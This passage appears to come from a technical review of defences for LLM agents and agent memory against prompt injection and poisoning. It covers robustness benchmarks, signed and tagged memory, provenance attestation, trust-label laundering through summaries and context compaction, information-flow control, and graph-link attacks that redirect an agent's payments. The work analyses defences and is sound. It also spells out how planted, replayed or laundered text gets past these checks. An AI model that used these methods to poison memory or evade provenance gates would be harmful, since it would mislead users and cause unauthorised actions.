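GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each column, so the attacks, model version or settings must have differed. The table therefore can't show how much more robust Opus 5 is than Astra.

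The 2.0% for Opus 5 covers only a fixed collection of attacks and is an average over scenarios, so it isn't a certificate with δ = 0.02. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%, presumably because the successes clustered in certain scenarios. An attacker who can choose the scenario will do better than the average.

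OpenAI's internal test shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% before. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra may simply have learned to recognise its style. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be at most 3.2%, but Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the figures for the previous models aren't the probability of a breach in actual use, and the same is true of the 8.5%.

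In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest in its headline that the problem may be solved. Zero successes would put the true share of vulnerable scenarios below about 2.3% with 95% confidence only if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, and they aren't, because future attackers will adapt to the new model. No attack had succeeded against an earlier model, Opus 4.8, in the same number of scenarios with its safeguards on and its extended reasoning off. With the reasoning on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat.

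The same figures do show that added safeguards can help a great deal. Without them, 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded. For the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported rates of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The newer model's higher rate without safeguards is more likely due to Anthropic strengthening its attacks between the two tests than to the model being weaker, since these rates depend on the attacker as well as the defence.

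Each company also decides which tests to run and when to drop them. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors (links to services such as email). By September, OpenAI had dropped its connector test because recent models scored too well for it to be informative. Google DeepMind's swarm study included Gemini models, but without their external filters. Anthropic tested injection robustness for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes resistance to indirect injection as improved.

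OpenAI also reports its injection results without a rate of false blocks, so they don't show how often Astra ignores a legitimate request that arrives by email. In Gray Swan's test, an attack counts only if an instruction makes the agent do something harmful, so an agent could score perfectly and still repeat the planted $50,000 limit to every employee who asked.

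## Signatures and source registries

A system that records who wrote each text can reject a planted notice about a company's expense limit without judging its wording. The record has to resist forgery, because anyone who can plant a notice can also put the finance department's name on it. Cryptographic signatures are good at preventing forgery, but they don't help against an attacker who has permission to sign, and much useful text is unsigned.

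### How SMSR tags an entry

Sharma's SMSR keeps a secret key K on the server, where only a signing service can use it. When the agent writes an entry to memory, the service joins the text, the session number and the time, and computes a tag:

tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a 256-bit number, called a tag. Changing a single letter of the message gives an unrelated tag, and nobody can compute the correct tag without the key. The store keeps each entry with its tag. When a question arrives, the system checks the tags, ignores every entry without a valid one, and retrieves the remaining entries most similar to the question.

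SMSR's tags are authentication codes rather than digital signatures, because the same key makes and checks them. With a digital signature, the writer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *MemLineage* (2026) uses such signatures for agent memory. Each registered writer has a pair of keys, and the system drops any entry whose signature doesn't match the writer's public key in a registry. SMSR has one key for everybody, so a valid tag shows only that an entry passed through the service, and the session number is the only link to a person.

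Sharma guarantees that an attacker without the key produces a valid tag with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, under the standard assumption that nobody can tell the function's output from random numbers. This amounts to a certificate with a δ of practically zero, however many untagged entries the attacker inserts. A content filter with such a small δ would have to block nearly every genuine update that an attacker could imitate, while the tag check blocks none if every genuine entry has a tag.

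The guarantee holds only if the key stays secret and every legitimate write goes through the signing service. Sharma recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module or a secrets manager and replacing it every 30 to 90 days, or at least weekly to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the service. Each replacement invalidates all earlier memories, so the genuine $10,000 rule would disappear until somebody entered it again. The service could re-tag old entries automatically, but it would also re-tag any false entry that already had a valid tag.

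Sharma's proposition also does not account for copying. The attackers it covers may have a stolen backup and the ability to add entries. They don't need the key, because an exact copy of an old entry, including its session number and time, still has a valid tag. An attacker could use such a copy to reinstate a withdrawn $50,000 notice.

The tag doesn't cover the entry's embedding either, so the attacker could give the copy an embedding that matches any question. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) extends signatures to stored embeddings. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) considers an attacker who can sign the embeddings too. Its stricter checks recompute each embedding from the text instead of using the stored one.

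### Outsiders and legitimate users

Sharma tested the tags against the same seven outsider attacks used on the home-made filter. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. With the tags, none succeeded in 105 trials, including trials with text written to evade filters. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without the tags.

The zero follows from the design, since the model never sees an untagged entry. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a similar check and explains its own zero the same way, so it doesn't count that result as a measurement of the model. It adds that signing memory entries protects only memory. An attacker who sends the agent a fake tool response bypasses the check, so every untrusted source of text needs one.

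The tags made no difference to attacks by legitimate users, whose entries the service tags like any others. In four tests, 14 or 15 of the 15 attacks succeeded, with or without the tags. When the agent wrote the false claim itself after talking to the attacker, that entry also got a valid tag and was retrieved in every trial.

Sharma calls the direct insertions "MINJA-style", after a published attack on agent memory. But MINJA works through conversation, so its entries would get valid tags, and the 0% result doesn't apply to it. Against such attackers, SMSR relies on its sampling and voting, which require the number of injected entries to be limited.

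If an outsider inserts the $50,000 expense-limit notice directly into the database, the notice has no valid tag, so the system can drop it and still admit the genuine one, which does. If an employee gets the agent to store the notice, both versions have valid tags. SMSR's check then admits both, so it never blocks the genuine update and always misses the attack. The two error probabilities again add up to 1, as in the paired-case theorem.

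The company could still use the session number to tell them apart if it knew which sessions belonged to finance staff and let only those sessions change expense rules. SMSR has no such rule about authority, and the rule would fail if the attacker worked in finance or had stolen a finance employee's password. The threat model in *MemLineage* likewise excludes attackers who have taken over a registered key.

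### Authentic but false

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed how much signatures can help in establishing who sent what. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to attack, and another tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Without signatures, he can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, because he hears the same thing in both cases. So without signatures, no method works unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

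If the generals sign their messages, a lieutenant can't invent an order from a loyal commander, and lieutenants who compare their orders will expose a commander who signed two different ones. The loyal lieutenants can then always agree on an order, however many traitors there are.

In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal lieutenants may agree on a bad order if the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues say the same of computers that take a reading from a faulty device. Their method ensures that all the working processors use the same value, even if it is meaningless, and for important readings they recommend several separate devices. They also add sequence numbers to signed messages, because anyone who has seen a signature can reuse it. SMSR has no such protection against old entries.

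A signature on the $50,000 notice would show that the finance department issued it, but not that the figure is right. A clerk may have typed an extra zero, or the department may have withdrawn the notice a week later. An answer can also cite an authentic source that didn't determine it. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that even when every retrieved document is authentic, passages the answer doesn't cite can influence it.

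### Attestation borrowed from software

Software companies have a similar problem, because an attacker who slips malicious code into a trusted supplier's product reaches all of its customers. They respond by signing a record of where each piece of software came from. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this practice to government documents. Each document arrives with a signed attestation that contains a hash of its text (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does), its source, a trust level and a timestamp. The system rejects documents with missing or forged signatures before they enter the store.

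Patil tested this on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions, with a standard authentication code standing in for real signatures. The results of the signature check alone resemble Sharma's:

| Attacker | Success, no defence | Success, signature check only |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma: outsider with access to the database | 93–100% | 0% |
| Sharma: legitimate user | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| Patil: outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% |
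| Patil: outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% |
| Patil: insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Patil: insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% |

RAGShield's full version reduced all of these attacks to 0%, but a set of content checks achieved the same result without signatures. One check flags a new document if its similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that it covers the same subject but makes a different claim. Another flags a document that too few others support. A genuine notice of a new expense limit could easily trigger either check.

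Patil reports no false alarms, but the checks run only on new documents, and the test as described added no genuine ones.

An insider who edited existing documents succeeded 17.5% of the time. Patil changed one number in each of 20 passages, and the content checks skipped them because they were already in the store. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, well above the first check's upper limit of 0.92, so that check would probably also miss an edited copy added as a new document. Rechecking each document's hash at retrieval would reveal the edit, unless the insider could also sign the new version.

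Signing everything in an existing store also marks as trusted whatever an attacker has already planted there. When Patil put false documents into the store before switching on the defence, a 2% share made no difference, but attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time with a 5% share and 12.9% of the time with a 10% share.

Patil also presents a theorem for stores in which only some documents are signed. It is supposed to limit an outsider's success rate to at most 1 − p times the undefended rate, where p is the share of documents that are signed. The proof relies on the fact that the attacker can plant text only in the unsigned part, but the bound doesn't follow from this. The system retrieves five documents per question, so five well-aimed unsigned documents could fill all the places even if 90% of the store were signed. The theorem is sound when p is 1, because the system then admits no unsigned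 text.

These figures come from the April 2026 version. Kapelinski and Kreutz, whose system for removing a compromised source is discussed below, say that a later version addresses a different problem.

### A list of approved building rules

A company that controls its own document store can keep a list of approved documents and their hashes instead of signing each one. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested such a list on official guidance to the UK building regulations. A wrong answer there, such as the wrong width for an escape stair, could be dangerous.

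The system, LightRAG, searches both passages of text and a graph of entities and relationships. A language model extracts these from the documents during indexing, along with a short description of each. The filter gives passages from listed documents a trust score of 2 and all other passages −1, which pushes unlisted passages below the cut-off for reaching the model.

In attacks on 72 questions, with up to five injected passages for each, the list reduced the attack success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 86%. The system didn't refuse any of these questions. A defence that combined the list with two other layers reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but answered only about 20% of the attacked questions.

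The remaining 2.3% was five of 216 answers, none of which cited an injected passage. In a later run, Yingyan He captured everything the model received for two questions on which the attack still worked. The false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions every time and never in the passages. LightRAG merges these descriptions from several documents and doesn't record which document each part came from, so the filter never checked them.

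The same gap let genuine text through. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety rules and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it on the approved list, and 17 with it in the store but not on the list, so leaving it off the list caused no measurable harm. The filter blocked all the unlisted amendment's passages, but its wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured.

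If the filter had also covered the descriptions, the score would presumably have dropped to about 3 out of 20, the same as without the amendment. Covering them would stop the remaining attacks, but it would also exclude every genuine amendment that nobody had listed yet. Yingyan He recommends checking documents before indexing and admitting amendments through an authenticated process. The number of updates lost would then depend on how quickly somebody listed each amendment.

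Delays matter because users of such a system need the latest rules, and an attacker can exploit that need. In each of three test cases, Yingyan He planted an invented 2026 amendment, one of which changed the width of an escape stair from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers presented the invented figure as current. Many also gave the correct figure but described it as superseded, so the automatic scoring marked those answers correct.

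Even without an attacker, official documents can lead to wrong answers. In tests on two larger collections, the system answered one of five questions about timing by presenting a rule from an authentic document as current when it was not yet in force.

### Removing a source after an attack

Signed records also help after somebody discovers an attack. *RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) describes a system that signs a record for every passage as it enters the store. The record includes the passage's hash, its web address and its supplier's identity. When an operator learns that an attacker controls a source, the system can find and delete everything that source supplied.

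In 206 documents that mixed genuine and injected passages, deleting whole documents removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 (52%) were genuine. Deleting passages by source removed only the 618 injected ones.

But this perfect result follows from the set-up. The data had no record of real sources, so the researchers assigned all the injected passages to one attacker who had supplied nothing else. If an attacker took over a finance employee's account, deleting everything from that account would also remove the genuine expense rules. The signed records include entry times, so an operator could delete only what arrived after the break-in, but somebody would have to work out when the break-in happened.

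The system can also trace a suspicious passage to its source by looking up its hash. It traced 99% of 500 injected passages, but only 69% when the researchers altered about 30% of them first and 50% when they altered about half. Such alterations make little difference if the investigator takes the passage from the store, where it hasn't changed. The five unaltered passages it missed were identical to passages from another source, so the lookup returned no source rather than an arbitrary one.

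Kapelinski and Kreutz stress that RAGTRAP doesn't detect or prevent attacks. It therefore provides no certificate for the period before somebody notices the attack. If the false expense limit led to only one wrong payment, it might never be investigated.

### Text that nobody has signed

All these defences work best where an organisation can control who adds text and can sign everything it admits. Few retrieval systems are set up this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the retrieval products of four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offered cryptographic provenance for the documents. The products provide citations, but these would not reveal tampering. Patil acknowledges that most government documents also lack signing infrastructure, although the US Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register.

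On the open web, rejecting unsigned text would discard most useful pages. If trusted sources had signed 5% of the useful pages on a subject, a system that accepted only signed pages would keep out unsigned attacks but also block the other 95%. If it accepted unsigned pages as well, the attacker could leave the signature off. Preferring signed pages when they exist would help with some questions, but not with those that only unsigned pages answer.

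Signatures also get lost when people copy text. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity that attaches a signed history to images and other media. A program can check that the history matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority. But anyone can remove the history, and the file then looks like any other unsigned file. If a news site copied a signed government notice into an article, the article would have no government signature, even if the site copied every word accurately.

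Until signatures become common, Patil suggests accepting weaker evidence, such as a secure connection to the expected web address. Such a connection confirms who controls the address today, which may not be who controlled it when an operator decided to trust it. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a study of two image datasets made up of web addresses, some on expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of each dataset. If a registry had listed the old addresses as trusted, content from the new owner would have been accepted too.

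Many people who plant text would willingly sign it. The companies that tried to get AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources promoted themselves under their own names, so a signature would only confirm the name already on the page. To reject their recommendations, a system would need a rule for which subjects to trust each source on, and few people could write such a rule for the whole web.

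An agent with signed memory can also turn unsigned web text into signed text. If the agent reads a page and saves a note about it, SMSR's service tags the note like any other entry, and the page's claim passes the check from then on.

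## Trust labels that follow text through rewriting and ranking

Instead of signing text, a system can give each text an origin label, a trust level that depends only on the channel it arrived on. For example, text the user types might count as trusted and text from a web page as untrusted. These labels have the same problem as SMSR's tags. If an agent's note about a web page counts as the agent's own text, any claim it repeats from the page gains trust without anyone checking it.

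### How untrusted text becomes trusted

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes three ways it can happen. Suppose a web page gives the company's expense limit as $50,000. The agent may summarise the page, and the summary reads like the agent's own knowledge. Or a trusted tool, such as the company's document search, may return the attacker's text, which the system labels as the tool's output. Or the attacker may plant several entries that agree, so that a system that checks for corroboration finds it.

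Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models obscure the source of text when they summarise it. For example, a model may store a web page's instruction to resume a certain workflow as the user's own workflow. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, at least 96% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history or something similar. The prompt asked for helpful memories and didn't mention sources, so a better prompt might lower that figure.

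On one set of rewritten-memory cases, a content filter cut the attack success rate from 93% to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On a second set, with more indirect attacks, it made no difference.

Laundering can also happen within one long conversation. When a conversation gets too long for the model, many agents replace the earlier turns with a summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the model's summary as if the user had written it.

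This undermines defences such as Progent, which uses the user's request to write a policy for which actions to allow. In the experiments, Progent wrote a new policy for each request, because the agent finished few later tasks when the policy was fixed at the start. In one test, the user had said which account to pay the rent to, and a notice that the agent read gave a different one. Progent never allowed a payment to the notice's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from the summary, it allowed the payment in 91% of cases with one model writing the policy and 59% with another.

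Fei and colleagues also prove a limit for any system that decides from text without knowing who wrote which part. Its chance of accepting a genuine record exceeds its chance of accepting a forged one by at most the total variation distance between the two cases. This result applies the earlier bound on false blocks plus missed attacks to summarising and deciding together. It fits their observation that frontier models flagged injected instructions when summarising but rarely flagged an account number given as plain data.

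Their remedy sends the user's authenticated messages, word for word, to the program that grants permissions, while the agent still reads the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 episodes with this change. But if the user asks the agent to pay the account listed on an invoice, the user's messages don't contain the account, so somebody has to authenticate the invoice.

### What Louck's theorems show

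Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an entry's trust level without approval from a trusted source or the user. Under the security condition, no untrusted entry may cause a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data out, unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user has just approved that action.

Under theorem T1, any defence that bases its decisions on an entry's content, or on a derivation record that laundering can break, is malleable and violates the condition. Under T2, a secure system must record each entry's origin when the entry is written. Under T3, recorded origins are sufficient if only the user or two independent trusted sources can override them.

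Louck checked these statements with TLC, a program that explores every state a small model of a system can reach. Louck's model has three memory slots and at most two sessions. A failure found this way is conclusive. For T1, TLC found a three-step attack: write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it and act on it. The same steps work in a larger memory because the attacker can ignore the extra slots.

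For T3, TLC checked all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation. That rules out every attack within the model, but not an attack that needs a fourth entry or a third session. To cover those, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. TLC confirmed the invariant for the small model, and Louck argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference.

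The argument is convincing, largely because the model makes the result easy to prove. In the model, an action can happen only if the gate's rule allows it, and that rule is the security condition itself. It is also an assumption of the model that paraphrasing changes an entry's wording but never its recorded origin. The proof doesn't show that real software can keep labels attached to rewritten text.

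T1 and T2 are also stronger than the check supports. A gate that refuses every action counts as deciding by content, and it never violates the condition. Sharma's theorem has the same gap, which can be closed the same way, by requiring the gate to allow some share of legitimate actions. For T2, Louck switched off the recording of origins and found a violation. This shows that Louck's design needs recorded origins, but a gate that asked the user to approve every consequential action would meet the condition without them.

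### Inherited distrust and independent confirmation

In Louck's design, a monitor outside the language model labels each entry when the agent writes it. Only text from the user or a trusted tool can support consequential actions. Anything derived from several texts gets the label of the least trusted one. This rule doesn't require inspecting a tool's internals, because the monitor labels the tool's output untrusted whenever any input is untrusted. This blocks the first two laundering routes.

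A value from an untrusted entry can still support an action if two independent trusted sources confirm it. For a supplier's new bank account, these might be the company's supplier register and the bank. Otherwise the user has to approve the action, and each approval is valid only once, for that exact tool, value and amount. Untrusted entries that agree with one another don't count as confirmation, which blocks the third route.

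Louck tested the design on eight models. Legitimate actions in the last column had confirmation from trusted sources.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Records of derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 0% for laundered attacks follows from the design, like SMSR's 0% against outsiders, because the monitor in the benchmark has the correct label for every entry. The 68% for content scoring also follows largely from that baseline's rule, which approves an action if any supporting entry looks benign or if two entries agree. Laundered entries therefore pass, and the result is the same as with no defence. The 100% for legitimate actions excludes actions that no trusted source confirmed, which Louck's design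 never allowed automatically and instead asked the user about.

A second test is better evidence about content filters. A language model rated each memory's maliciousness from 0 to 100, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. The test included a total of 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions across three models.

| Blocking threshold | Laundered attacks that succeeded (of 81) | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) |
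|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | all |
| 100 | 45 | all |

No threshold stopped every attack while allowing every legitimate action. The gate in the first row refuses everything and is the counterexample to T1. A stronger judge might have done better at the other thresholds, but it could not have distinguished cases with identical wording.

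Louck also ran the monitor on Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites entries as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The labels survived because the monitor keeps them in its own records, which Mem0 can't rewrite.

The guarantee still requires a limit on how many trusted sources are compromised, rather than on how many texts are injected. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations brought this back to 0%. Two sources that copy the same upstream database can fail together, so the monitor counts sources from the same organisation or data supply as one, but somebody has to specify which sources are related.

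Louck's rule, as printed, also appears to miss untrusted entries that affect only the reasons for an action. It looks for untrusted entries that supply the value that matters in the action, such as the payee, so it blocks a payment if a planted entry gives a supplier's new account number. But suppose an employee asks the agent to pay a $40,000 invoice, and a planted entry gives $50,000 as the limit above which expenses need approval. The payee and the amount both come from the employee, and the false limit only removes the reason to ask for approval. The rule would apparently allow the payment, although Louck's stated goal is that no untrusted entry should cause one.

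### The cost of inheriting distrust

A stricter rule would count everything the agent has read as a possible influence on what it does next, but then almost everything becomes untrusted. If an agent summarises a finance announcement and an outside email together, the whole summary inherits the email's untrusted label. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes how labels can get lost when a model paraphrases and combines texts, but also how treating all derived text as untrusted could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

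Xu and colleagues label individual claims instead of whole memories. A claim that supports an action gets the authority of its least trusted source, so an outside email in the same summary needn't lower the authority of a claim that came only from the finance department. If the system can't tell which source a claim came from, it keeps all the possible sources and uses the authority of the least trusted. With correct records of origin, the system blocked all the unauthorised high-risk actions they tested. They acknowledge that forged or mistaken records would break this protection.

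Other methods try to identify which inputs actually influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for unnecessary inherited labels. Its method removed half of them for one small model, but missed an influence in 3.9% of episodes. These misses let none of the tested attacks through. Still, a rule that drops labels based on estimates can drop one it should keep, and an attacker could look for those cases.

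### Guarantees about actions and about answers

Louck states that the design protects actions but doesn't stop untrusted text from biasing answers. In the tests, biased answers remained common under every defence, including Louck's own. An employee who asks about the expense limit may still be told it is $50,000. The system can show where the figure came from, but if she believes it and places the order herself, the gate has no agent action to check.

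*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two earlier designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that keep untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's steps and check each tool call against fixed rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels the planning model's entire context. If one untrusted text enters the context, the whole context becomes untrusted and the agent can't take a consequential action. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo.

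FIDES would therefore block the $40,000 payment if the planning model had read the false limit, even though the limit appears nowhere in the payment. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the planning model needs information from the text, it can query a second model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

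The company's rules might allow actions based on a yes-or-no answer, since it carries only one bit of untrusted information. This is a sensible way to block an instruction to email data to an outsider, which needs more than one bit. But an attacker can get around the expense limit with one bit, by making the answer "no" when the planning model checks whether a $40,000 invoice needs approval.

Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential, though they note that a system could check those too. It would then have to withhold any answer based on untrusted text. This would block the false answer about the limit, but also every correct answer that depends on an unlabelled or untrusted source.

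In Louck's benchmark, a baseline modelled on CaMeL and FIDES stopped no attacks, but this baseline treats everything in memory as trusted. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that its failure doesn't show that every version of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. *SPA* (2026), for example, carries labels from one query to the next, and its second model's output inherits the labels of whatever that model read, so summarising text can't raise its trust level.

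Jiang and colleagues go further than Louck by also restricting what the agent can read. Their agent holds untrusted text only as sealed references. Before it can open one, a person or another model must approve the request at a gate that displays the exact text, its source and the user's instruction. If two runs have the same starting point, user input, random choices, and gate displays and decisions, the agent behaves identically in both, however much the hidden text differs. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the core of this result for runs of any length, whereas TLC's exhaustive check covered three slots and two sessions.

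This guarantee covers answers as well as actions, but it depends on the decisions at the gate. If the person or model deciding approves the $50,000 notice, the agent can repeat it, and Jiang and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't establish factual correctness. In their tests, no attack succeeded when language models made the decisions. But only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so the tests hardly challenged the models' judgement. The models also refused useful text. With one agent, Kimi-K2.5, a score for useful abilities fell from 90 with perfect decisions to 50 when a small Qwen model decided.

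### Trust as a ranking weight

Instead of blocking untrusted text, a system can rank it lower. Karunanidhi tested this on the memory where screening had refused none of the 360 planted false statements. The system scores each entry with a weighted sum, whose main terms are

wₛ × similarity to the query + wₜ × trust

where trust is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for the ordinary conversations in the test. An untrusted entry therefore starts 0.7 × wₜ behind. It ranks above an ordinary one, other things being equal, if its advantage in similarity is greater than

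0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. The planted entries copied the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the query than the genuine evidence, so the trust term couldn't offset their advantage. Accuracy was 0.317 with the default weights and 0.300 with trust switched off, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). The system belongs to Karunanidhi's own company, which had shipped it with the default weights.

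Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475, compared with 0.850 before the attack. Planted entries fell from 20% to 8.8% of those retrieved.

In that test, only the planted entries were untrusted, so the label alone identified them. Karunanidhi then also marked harmless entries that no question depended on, 18.7% of the store, as untrusted. The higher weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. Karunanidhi acknowledges that part of this gain came from removing irrelevant entries along with the planted ones.

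The final test had no attacker, but the entries containing the answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the trust weight to 0.0417 (5 of 120 answers) with the higher weight, and the system retrieved none of the entries with the evidence. The model usually said it didn't know, which is better than a false answer, but the memory had become useless. If the finance department announced its new limit by email, and the system treated email as untrusted, employees relying on the system would probably never learn of it.

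Karunanidhi concludes that the higher weight works by excluding untrusted text, not by preferring trusted text. That fits what happened to the genuine entries, but in the first test more than one planted entry per question still got through. Planted entries that copy the question's wording can overcome a penalty that keeps genuine entries out. A large trust weight can therefore harm honest authors on untrusted channels more than it harms an attacker who tailors text to rank highly in retrieval.

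Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota on how many retrieved entries can be untrusted. The quota would stop untrusted entries from filling more than their share, without letting trusted entries push them all out. Karunanidhi acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

The results suggest that the quota would have to be small. Without a defence, about three of the 15 retrieved entries were planted, so a quota of three would have let the same attack through. With a quota of one, a planted entry would probably take the only place, since planted entries ranked first for every question when the system ignored trust. The quota would then exclude genuine untrusted evidence as completely as the higher weight did.

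A quota could still help the voting methods described earlier. Their certificates require a bound on the number of injected texts, and a quota on untrusted texts enforces one if no injected text carries a trusted label. The vote would then protect the answer where several trusted entries support it, but not where the only evidence is untrusted.

### Authentic records chosen through untrusted links

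An attacker may be able to influence which entries the system retrieves even if every entry has the right label. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), largely from the same group as the work on compaction, studies memories that store records in a graph. Links connect each record to the people, places and topics it mentions, and the system uses these links to choose which records the model reads. In a shared memory, any user or agent with write permission can add links as well as records.

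In one example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. The attacker, another agent, adds only six links to the shared graph, and these move an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results. The first agent then pays the wrong author. A check on the records it read finds nothing wrong, because they were all authentic and correctly labelled, and the model never reads the links.

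HippoRAG2, one of the systems they tested, chooses records with Personalized PageRank. This method imagines a walker who starts at the topics in the question, follows links at random and keeps returning to the start. The system retrieves the records with the largest share of the walker's visits. A new link from a starting topic to another record diverts some of those visits. For links of weight W, the diverted share is approximately

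(1 − α) Σ π(s) × W / (W + str(s))

where the sum runs over the starting topics s, π(s) is the share of visits to s, str(s) is the total weight of its existing links, and α is the chance of returning to the start at each step. The record that the attacker links to, which somebody else wrote, gets in if this exceeds the gap between its score and that of the last record retrieved. In one example the gap was 0.00076 and five links diverted 0.00079, so the wrong record entered the results in fifth place.

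An operator can compute both numbers before any attack. Fei and colleagues recorded predictions for a new graph before attacking it, and these ranked the vulnerable questions almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). A changed selection often does no harm, because the correct record may still be retrieved. When the agent had to record transfers, such links misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers it would otherwise have recorded correctly.

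The damage was far greater in Graphiti, another graph memory, when it ranked facts by how often people had mentioned them. Resubmitting a few of another user's facts made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. Graphiti also marks a fact as expired when a later statement contradicts it. One contradicting sentence from another speaker often made it drop a genuine fact, and an application that searched only current facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong. A colleague who said that the $10,000 limit no longer applied might therefore remove the finance department's rule without adding any record that the model would later read.

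Discarding retrieved records that lie close to untrusted links made retrieval worse, because the attacker chooses where the links end and the check therefore removes the victim's own records. In one test, the correct record stayed in the results for 17% of attacked questions with the check and 50% without it.

Fei and colleagues propose counting a writer's link only if it touches one of that writer's own records. They prove that, under this rule, a writer who adds links can change the PageRank scores of other people's records only in proportion to the scores of the writer's own records. On a memory of two-person conversations with no attack, the rule did not worsen retrieval, whereas ignoring everything the other person wrote lowered recall by 17.9 percentage points. In both Graphiti attacks, the rule left one wrong answer.

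The rule still leaves an attacker some influence. An attacker who attaches very many records to the topics in a question can absorb the visits that would have reached other records. The researchers estimate that this could push out the correct record for up to 9.7% of questions in their conversation memory. The proof also limits each writer separately, so an attacker with several accounts gets an allowance for each one.
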